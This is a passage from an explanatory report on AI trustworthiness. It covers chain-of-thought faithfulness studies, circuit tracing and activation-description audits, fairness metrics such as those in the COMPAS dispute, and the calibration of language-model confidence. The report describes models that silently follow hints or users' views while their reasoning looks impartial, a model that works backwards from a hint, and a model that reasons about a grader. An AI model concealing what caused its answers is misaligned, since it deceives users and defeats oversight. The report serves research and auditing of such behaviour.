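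The replication also contradicts some of Anthropic's system cards, which described these tests as unworkable because newer models hardly used the hints. Every Claude model in the replication still followed some hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. All 30 models were less likely to acknowledge correct hints than incorrect ones. The typical gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. However, many of the newest models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned the hints.

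In ordinary use, a model may pick up a user's opinions from her emails or notes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as whether a county should take in refugees. Signs of the user's views appeared either in her message or in material that the model received through a tool. When answers matched those views, all 15 models were less likely to state that they had tailored the answer if the information came through a tool. They were also less likely to state this if they had to infer the views from raw material, such as emails, than if a summary stated them. An agent with access to a user's inbox may therefore tailor its answers to her views while its reasoning looks impartial.

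Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. Any short text about a huge calculation must omit much of it, so the explanation may be true but incomplete. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the models had been using the text they wrote. They also tested whether models would mention the hint if they answered the same question repeatedly. When the hint came from a professor, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. For hints hidden in data or marked with black squares, more attempts made little difference.

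This is a good reason not to treat a 25% acknowledgement rate as a 75% rate of invented reasoning, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. If a model recommends a drug because the doctor's notes suggest she prefers it, she needs to know that, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound. Barez and colleagues therefore require a faithful account to include every critical cause of the answer, but not every step of the calculation.

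Training can cause such omissions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. The model was rewarded for correct answers and learned to follow the hints, but it seldom mentioned them. Changing the training method made its reasoning more faithful.

### Tracing the steps inside a network

Researchers can also study what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A single unit in a network usually has several unrelated functions, so they trained a replacement for part of the network that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million units, of which only a few are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers call these units features,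 whereas in feature attribution the word refers to inputs.

Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it. Then, for a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the later feature. Removing the weak connections leaves a diagram of the main steps from prompt to answer, which they call a circuit.

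One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas inside the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas step had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

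Circuit tracing can also catch unfaithful explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. They also gave it a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written solution reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8, but the circuit showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to a value that would fit.

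These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only a small part of what the model did. The method uses the model's attention patterns, which move information between words, without explaining them. The researchers warn that it could easily miss the calculation that matters for safety.

Much of the 2026 work on circuit analysis has tried to make it faster or its results easier to read. *ADAG* (2026) groups related features automatically, then uses one language model to propose a label for each group and another to score the label. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected sentences of a model's reasoning to find where the text doesn't match the internal calculation.

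Anthropic has also developed a way to turn a model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors commonly use such descriptions before a model's release. In Claude Opus 4.8, auditors found cases where the model appeared to reason about how a grader would judge its work, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

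A description can be false even when the second model reconstructs the pattern accurately from it. Suppose the first model always writes "a sad poem" when the activity concerns tax law. The second model can learn what this phrase stands for and reconstruct the pattern perfectly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a pattern while misdescribing what it does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the inventors warned that nothing in the training forces descriptions to be faithful, yet users rely mainly on the reconstruction score. Researchers have since added training against unsupported claims. Auditors can use the descriptions to decide where to look, but they need to change the internal state, as in the Dallas experiment, before concluding that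 a description is right.

Some researchers have lowered their ambitions. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained why his team now favours work it can check on measurable tasks with today's models. A monitor that detects bad behaviour can be useful even if nobody fully understands the network.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds like a good reason to the reader. Plausibility therefore depends on what the reader knows and expects, whereas faithfulness depends on the model. Claude's explanation that it carried the one was plausible because it matched what people learn at school. LIME's explanation that the program relied on "Posting" was faithful, even though "Posting" is an implausible reason to call a post atheist. It gave users a good reason to distrust a program that was right 94% of the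 time.

The difference affects how much a doctor can learn from an explanation. Suppose that 70 of every 100 marks on portable scans are right, and that the program can produce a convincing explanation for 90% of its marks, right or wrong. She will be convinced by 63 right marks and 27 wrong ones, so 70% of the marks that convince her will be right, the same share as among all the marks. Now suppose that the explanations are faithful, and that wrong marks more often come from visibly bad reasons, so that explanations still convince her for 90% of the right marks but only 30% of the wrong ones. She will be convinced by 63 right marks and 9 wrong ones, so 87.5% of them will be right.

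People often treat plausible accounts as faithful. Barez and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 recent research papers that used chains of thought. It classified 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as relying on the chain of thought to be a true account of what the model that wrote it had done.

A faithful explanation doesn't always expose an error, since a program can be wrong for reasons that look sound. But a plausible explanation unconnected to the program's actual reasons can't help the doctor tell right marks from wrong ones. It may still persuade her to accept more of both, and so raise her trust in a program that is no more trustworthy than before.

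## Fairness: what can be guaranteed and for whom

A program can give faithful reasons for its marks and still serve some patients far worse than others. Suppose it reads 94% of scans correctly for nine tenths of a hospital's patients and 54% for the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%. A doctor who expects it to be right 90% of the time trusts it 4 percentage points too little for most patients and 36 points too much for the rest.

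To correct this, she needs separate figures for each group, like those in a model card, but these are least precise for small groups. A test of 1,000 scans would include about 100 from the minority, so the measured accuracy could easily be 10 points too high or too low. A group that makes up 1% of patients would contribute about ten scans, too few to support any conclusion.

### How unfair treatment gets in

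A model trained on past decisions learns to repeat them. If an employer used to reject qualified women, those rejections count as correct answers when a hiring model is trained on the employer's records.

Records of events can mislead too. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the data show only whom the police arrested. Suppose that 30% of released defendants in each of two districts reoffend, and that the police catch 60% of them in one district and 40% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 18% and 12%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first district as one and a half times as risky as people in the second, and its developers can't discover the error by checking the model against the same records.

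In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a program US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The program predicted patients' future costs instead of their illness, and hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

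Training also puts small groups at a disadvantage, because errors on them barely affect the average performance it is meant to improve. A rule that improves predictions for 95% of patients may score well on average even if it worsens them for the other 5%.

Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't solve these problems, because a postcode, a college or a gap in employment can stand in for the missing fact. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) note in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that scoring rules can be biased even if they don't use group membership. Deleting the information also makes it harder to check for bias.

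Finally, an organisation may use a system on people unlike those it was built for. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of Hispanic defendants, warns that risk tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities. COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, has a similar problem with women. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its maker, Northpointe, offered a separate version for women, but Broward County in Florida did not use it. In that county, 61.2% of the men COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women it rated high risk.

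### Four definitions

Researchers have turned fairness into many formal requirements. Four of them cover most of the debate, here for a tool that gives defendants a risk score and labels those above a cut-off "high risk":

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The tool labels the same share of each group high risk. |
| Equal error rates | Among people who will not reoffend, it wrongly labels the same share of each group high risk. Among people who will, it misses the same share of each group. |
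| Calibration within groups | Among people with the same score, the same share of each group reoffends. |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar scores, whatever their group. |

Calibration here is a property of scores, not of anyone's trust. Kleinberg and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires that 30% of the people who score 0.3 in each group reoffend, and likewise for other scores. A related requirement, predictive parity, applies only to the label, so "high risk" must be right equally often in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a well-calibrated score can fail this test. For instance, if the cut-off is 5 out of 10, most people labelled high risk may score 9 in one group and 6 in the other, which could make the label right more often in the first group.

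Equal selection rates make sense for jobs or university places, where the law may call for similar proportions. Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. An employer could also achieve equal rates by hiring the best men and choosing women at random, which would be unfair to the best women.

Individual fairness rules this out. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) express it as a limit on how far two scores may differ:

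*d*ₒᵤₜ(P(*x*), P(*y*)) ≤ *f*(*d*ᵢₙ(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* and *y* are two people, P gives their scores, *d*ᵢₙ measures how different the people are, *d*ₒᵤₜ measures how different their scores are, and *f* sets the largest permitted difference in scores. If *f* doubles the distance, two applicants 3 points apart on *d*ᵢₙ may receive scores up to 6 points apart. Choosing *d*ᵢₙ is difficult because somebody has to decide whether, for example, a degree from a less famous university makes an applicant different, and much of the argument about fairness becomes an argument about that decision.

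### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova connects the error rates to predictive parity with one equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

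The equation follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them high risk. For each person it labels correctly, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV others high risk on average, so multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly labeled high risk. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the FPR.

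Now take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be right in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B. The developers could raise group B's false positive rate to 30% by wrongly labelling 180 more people, but only 37% of the high-risk labels in that group would then be right.

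### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica, a US news organisation, matched the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County to later court records and counted every medium or high score as "higher risk". Its 2016 analysis produced these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
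| Labelled low risk, among those who did | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that, by the measure in the last row, the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores and colleagues also defended the tool, because its scores were well calibrated for each group.

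Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between groups, a score with the predictive parity that Northpointe defended must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for black ones, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27.5% by the equation, still far below the 44.9% for black defendants. Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

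Each measure's verdict on COMPAS reverses when the comparison is between men and women instead of between races. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Downey, 2025) gives counts that imply a false positive rate of about 32% for both sexes. But 63.5% of the men labelled high risk reoffended, compared with only about 51% of the women. COMPAS therefore treated the sexes alike by the false positive rates that ProPublica emphasised, but was unfair to women by Northpointe's own measure. Anyone who accepts only one of these measures has to accept its verdict on both race and sex.

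The data were also flawed because ProPublica kept some reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a full two-year follow-up, but dropped comparable people who had not reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the flaw lowers the predictive values but hardly changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

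The difference was mathematically unavoidable, but it can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which a high-risk label brings a fixed extra penalty. If that penalty were 30 days in jail, the figures above would mean that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants.

### What is impossible, and what isn't

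Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend, and the same for people who don't. A tool can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. Let reoffenders have an average score of *y* and everyone else an average of *x*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so:

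*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, and therefore *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of these two cases. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies when a judge estimates the risks instead of software.

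Better prediction narrows the gap between the groups' false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the rates in the example fall from 30% and 7.5% to 5% and about 1.3%. A court can also equalise one kind of error and let the other vary, though the other may then rise sharply. If it kept the PPV at 0.7 and cut group A's false positive rate to 7.5%, it would miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders.

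Changing the consequences of a score may be more useful. Chouldechova points out that US federal courts intended one risk tool to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, where a high score can lead to help instead of punishment. A false positive then means that someone gets support they didn't need, which is a much smaller injustice than jail.

### Remedies before, during and after training

The best remedy before training is often to correct the labels or collect more data on the people the system serves badly. If that is impossible, developers can change how much each example counts in training. Suppose an employer had 50 male and 50 female applicants and hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. At equal rates, it would have hired 20 of each. Kamiran and Calders' 2012 method would give each hired woman a weight of 2 and each hired man a weight of two thirds, and adjust the weights of rejected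 applicants in the same way. This removes the link between sex and hiring from the training data, but it assumes that the link was unjustified.

During training, developers can add a penalty for unequal treatment. Suppose one model has an error rate of 8% and a gap of 10 points between groups, and another has an error rate of 9% and a gap of 2 points. If each point of gap counts as much as 0.05 points of error, the first model has the lower total, 8.5 against 9.1. If each counts as much as 0.2 points, the second does, 9.4 against 10. This weight can't be derived mathematically, so somebody has to choose how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

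After training, developers can use a different cut-off score for each group, as Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016. This requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision, and anti-discrimination law may forbid using that information. The fairness shields that Cano Córdoba built also work after training, but their guarantee covers a fixed number of decisions. Repeating a shield that keeps the gap between groups within a limit in each period does not always keep it within that limit over the long run. Suppose a lender approves 80% of both men and women in a month when 90 men and 10 women apply, and 20% of both in a month when 10 men and 90 women apply. Neither month has a gap, but over the two months the lender has approved 74% of the men and 26% of the women.

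All these methods can make groups equal by making results worse for the better-served group. Developers could equalize the scan program's accuracy by lowering it to 54% for everyone, but that would help no patient. For medical tools in particular, setting a performance target for the worst-served group seems better than aiming for a small gap between groups.

### Multicalibration

A system can look fair to every group that its developers check and still fail where those groups overlap. Suppose that a model gives everyone a 50% risk, and that the true risks in four groups of equal size are:

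| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 70% | 30% |
| Old | 30% | 70% |

The average is 50% for women, men, young people and old people, so the model is calibrated for each of these groups. But it is wrong by 20 points for young women, old women, young men and old men, and everyone belongs to one of these four smaller groups.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed multicalibration in 2018 to deal with this. It requires calibration within every sufficiently large subgroup that can be defined by a chosen family of simple rules, including subgroups that overlap. An algorithm searches for a subgroup whose members have similar scores that are too high or too low on average, corrects those scores, and searches again. If the subgroup contains a share *q* of all people and its scores are off by *δ* on average, the correction lowers the model's average squared error by *qδ*². Scores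 and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so this error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0. If every correction involves at least 5% of people and an error of at least 0.1, each lowers the average squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the search must end after at most 2,000 corrections.

Multicalibration is unusually good for calibrated trust because its scores roughly match actual outcome rates in many subgroups, so users can rely on them, and because correcting the scores improves accuracy instead of reducing it. It still leaves error rates unequal when base rates differ, as the impossibility results require. It also needs enough data on each subgroup, and any errors in the labels carry over into the scores.

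### Language models in hiring

Employers can ask a language model to judge applications without training it on any hiring records, so they may have no data of their own to correct. Researchers usually test such models by giving them the same résumé under different names. In 2025, An and colleagues ran this test on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

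Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger differences in interview rates under more realistic conditions. In simple tests, telling models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias. When the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Any differences favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer race from a candidate's college, and this was not apparent in their written reasoning.

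The two studies disagree about Black men, so it is too simple to conclude that language models are biased against a particular group. The result depends on the model, the instructions and the details of the task. An employer that tests a model with a short prompt learns little about how it will behave with a long one. Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments. Updates are another reason to test again. Domingues and colleagues, for example, found that training a model on insecure code made it discriminate more.

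In the open models, Karvonen and Marks also tried finding the directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralising them while the model was running. This usually cut the differences to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of performance. Customers who reach a model only through its maker's service can't do this themselves.

### Whether people notice unfairness

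Under these definitions, unfairness is a pattern across many decisions, but an applicant sees only one. She can't tell from her own rejection whether the error rate for people like her is 7.5% or 30%, so her trust may not adjust when the system is unfair.

In 2020, Wang, Harper and Zhu tested what shapes people's judgments of an algorithm's fairness. They told participants about an algorithm that decided whether to grant them a benefit, and varied both the decision and the description of the algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of describing it as very biased against particular groups. A system could therefore gain a reputation for fairness by deciding in favour of most of the people it assesses.

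Seeing many decisions does not necessarily make people better at judging them. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants to guess people's occupations from short biographies, with advice from an AI model and highlights showing which words had influenced that advice. Participants considered the model less fair and overruled it more often when the highlighted words were about gender. But the highlights did not help them tell right advice from wrong. When the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, participants tended to accept errors that matched gender stereotypes.

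Software can do some of the monitoring for unfair decisions. Biewer and colleagues designed a monitor for a university that uses a program to score applicants for doctoral study. For each applicant, the monitor searches for similar, imaginary applicants whose scores differ from the real applicant's by more than the individual-fairness limit. If it finds one, it alerts the employee who oversees admissions. The method grew out of research on diesel cars whose software cleaned their exhaust properly only under test conditions. The monitor needs no data on race or sex, but its alarms are sensible only if the chosen measure of similarity is. It also can't ensure that overseers correct a biased score.

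### Data rules in the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act addresses several of these causes for high-risk systems. Providers must examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when crime predictions send police to a district, where they then make more arrests. Data sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose.

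Checking for bias can conflict with privacy. Comparing error rates by ethnic origin requires knowing or estimating people's ethnic origin, which EU law treats as sensitive data. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The EU's stated reasons include that users can also introduce bias and that tools such as those for assessing permit applications can shut some groups out of public services.

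Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the conditions for processing sensitive data to correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymous data must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must secure the sensitive data, limit its reuse and delete it once the bias is corrected. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". The National Law Review reports that two EU data protection bodies asked for the stricter standard in January 2026. The Parliament and the member states' governments restored it.

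Article 4a allows these checks but does not require them. A provider of a high-risk system still has duties under Article 10, but the maker of an ordinary chatbot may find it cheaper and legally safer not to run the checks.

The Act also doesn't state which definition of fairness a system must meet or how large a gap is acceptable, which makes it hard for companies to comply. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises this vagueness and proposes a public dashboard that would show several fairness measures for each system, with independent audits. The paper is based partly on the 2021 draft, but the final text leaves the same questions open.

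A counterargument is that no metric can capture fairness. Chouldechova, whose equation did much to clarify the metrics, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A perfectly calibrated score can still serve an unjust policy, and every error rate is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct, even if they reflect unequal policing. Metrics also omit much of what people mean by fair treatment, such as a chance to hear the reasons for a decision and appeal it. A single legal threshold might encourage companies to meet it and ignore other aspects of fairness.

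For these reasons, passing a fairness test does not guarantee that a system is fair, but measuring is still worthwhile. Without separate figures for each group, nobody would know that the scan program is right only 54% of the time for a tenth of its patients. Publishing several measures for each one, with the number of cases behind them, would also let patients and courts argue about whether the remaining differences are justified.

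## Confidence estimates: when stated certainty can be believed

Even if a doctor knows the scan program is right on 94% of a group's scans, she can't tell which of the next 100 answers will be the six or so wrong ones. She could find them by checking all 100, but then the program would save her no work. A confidence score for each scan could point her to the doubtful answers, provided that answers with lower scores are wrong more often.

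### What a good score has to do

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. This is called confidence calibration, and it is separate from calibrated trust.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

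ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Take a program that answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This figure does not show that the program is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. It also depends on how the answers are binned. If the tester put all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence would be 78% and accuracy 74%, so the error would halve to 0.04.

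A low error isn't enough either. If the program stated 74% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the doctor couldn't tell which answers to check. Testers therefore also use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a program that always states 74%. The program in the table has an AUROC of only 0.59.

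The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The program in the table scores 0.194, slightly worse than the 0.192 it would get by always stating 74%. If it stated 80% and 65% instead of 90% and 60%, it would score 0.187.

A model's confidence scores can be useful for ranking its answers even when they are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, then try to settle them. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average confidence was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its scores still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC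 of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these scores to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to predict whether it would succeed.

### Four ways to get a score from a language model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.71 here. Both figures depend on the exact wording, and a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", although both are right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that token probabilities were the best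 confidence signal for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It also found that in free-form answers they mostly reflected fluency, and confidence expressed in words worked better.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten name the same drug, the confidence score is 80%. This works without access to the model's internals, but asking ten times takes ten times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

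The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a percentage. However, the model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing forces the number to reflect the evidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that a model's stated confidence better predicts whether it will commit to an answer than whether the answer is right.

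Developers can also train a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. They fit it to activity recorded on thousands of questions with known answers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used only the activity after a model had read a question and before it wrote anything. Their probes, trained on trivia, also predicted success on other kinds of factual question, and did so better than the models' own stated confidence.

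### How well the scores work

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared several methods on a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B. On trivia questions they found:

| Method | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.309 | 0.700 |
| Agreement across five answers | 0.134 | 0.793 |
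| Token probabilities | 0.147 | 0.841 |
| Token probabilities combined with agreement | 0.167 | 0.841 |

The AUROC figures deserve more weight than the ECE figures, because the researchers rescaled the token probabilities using the test questions, which affects ECE. Stated percentages did worst on both measures. On school mathematics problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but 65.1% of its answers were correct.

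Other comparisons rank the methods differently. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found agreement best on every measure in two models, while *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found no method reliable on its own in a small test with 50 hard science questions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer one possible explanation. They kept each answer and its stated confidence the same and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probabilities. The average AUROC of those probabilities was 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.70, so the preceding text could determine which method scored higher.

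Probes are well calibrated on factual questions. Xi and colleagues tested two models that reason at length before answering, and the probes' ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated percentages. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the ECE was 0.014 with the probe and 0.529 with stated percentages on a set of questions that the probe had not been trained on. But the probe mainly showed which questions the model could answer. It was much weaker at identifying which of several answers to the same question was right, and its percentages were not accurate on mathematics problems. Because most users have no access to a model's internals, Xi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to output the probe's scores, which cut the ECE of its stated confidence on unfamiliar question sets from 0.542 to 0.113.

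Stated percentages matter most in practice because users can see them. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. Most were underconfident on easy science questions. Confidence seems to change less than accuracy as questions get harder, and people show the same pattern.

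The same model can therefore be well calibrated on one test and overconfident on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by agents, the same model gave almost all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but about 82% of them were correct. On the open conjectures, the Ultra version was overconfident by 51 points.

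Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model's confidence can be believed. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, the top model gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39, while the second gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. (This error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.) *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Five had worse Brier scores than a program that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest Google models in the test.

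Users can rarely look up how well calibrated a model is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the published reports for nine recent models and found no calibration results, although these would have been easy to calculate for most of the benchmarks in those reports.

Comparing scores from different models is riskier still. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a quiz tournament in which each human team had two AI teammates. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When teams based a decision on the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Good scores might not have been enough, since people don't always use them well. Villavicencio, Pan and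 Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that highlighting uncertain words made users agree with a model more often without reliably making them more accurate.

### What preference training and long reasoning do

Companies commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If 70% of people prefer the first answer in a pair, a model matching them would favour it 70% of the time, but training tends to push the figure higher. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right. After preference training, four open models had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.14 and 0.20. The researchers chose these models because they were poorly calibrated,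 so the figures aren't typical, but OpenAI had reported the same kind of calibration loss in GPT-4.

Scoring rules add to the problem. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

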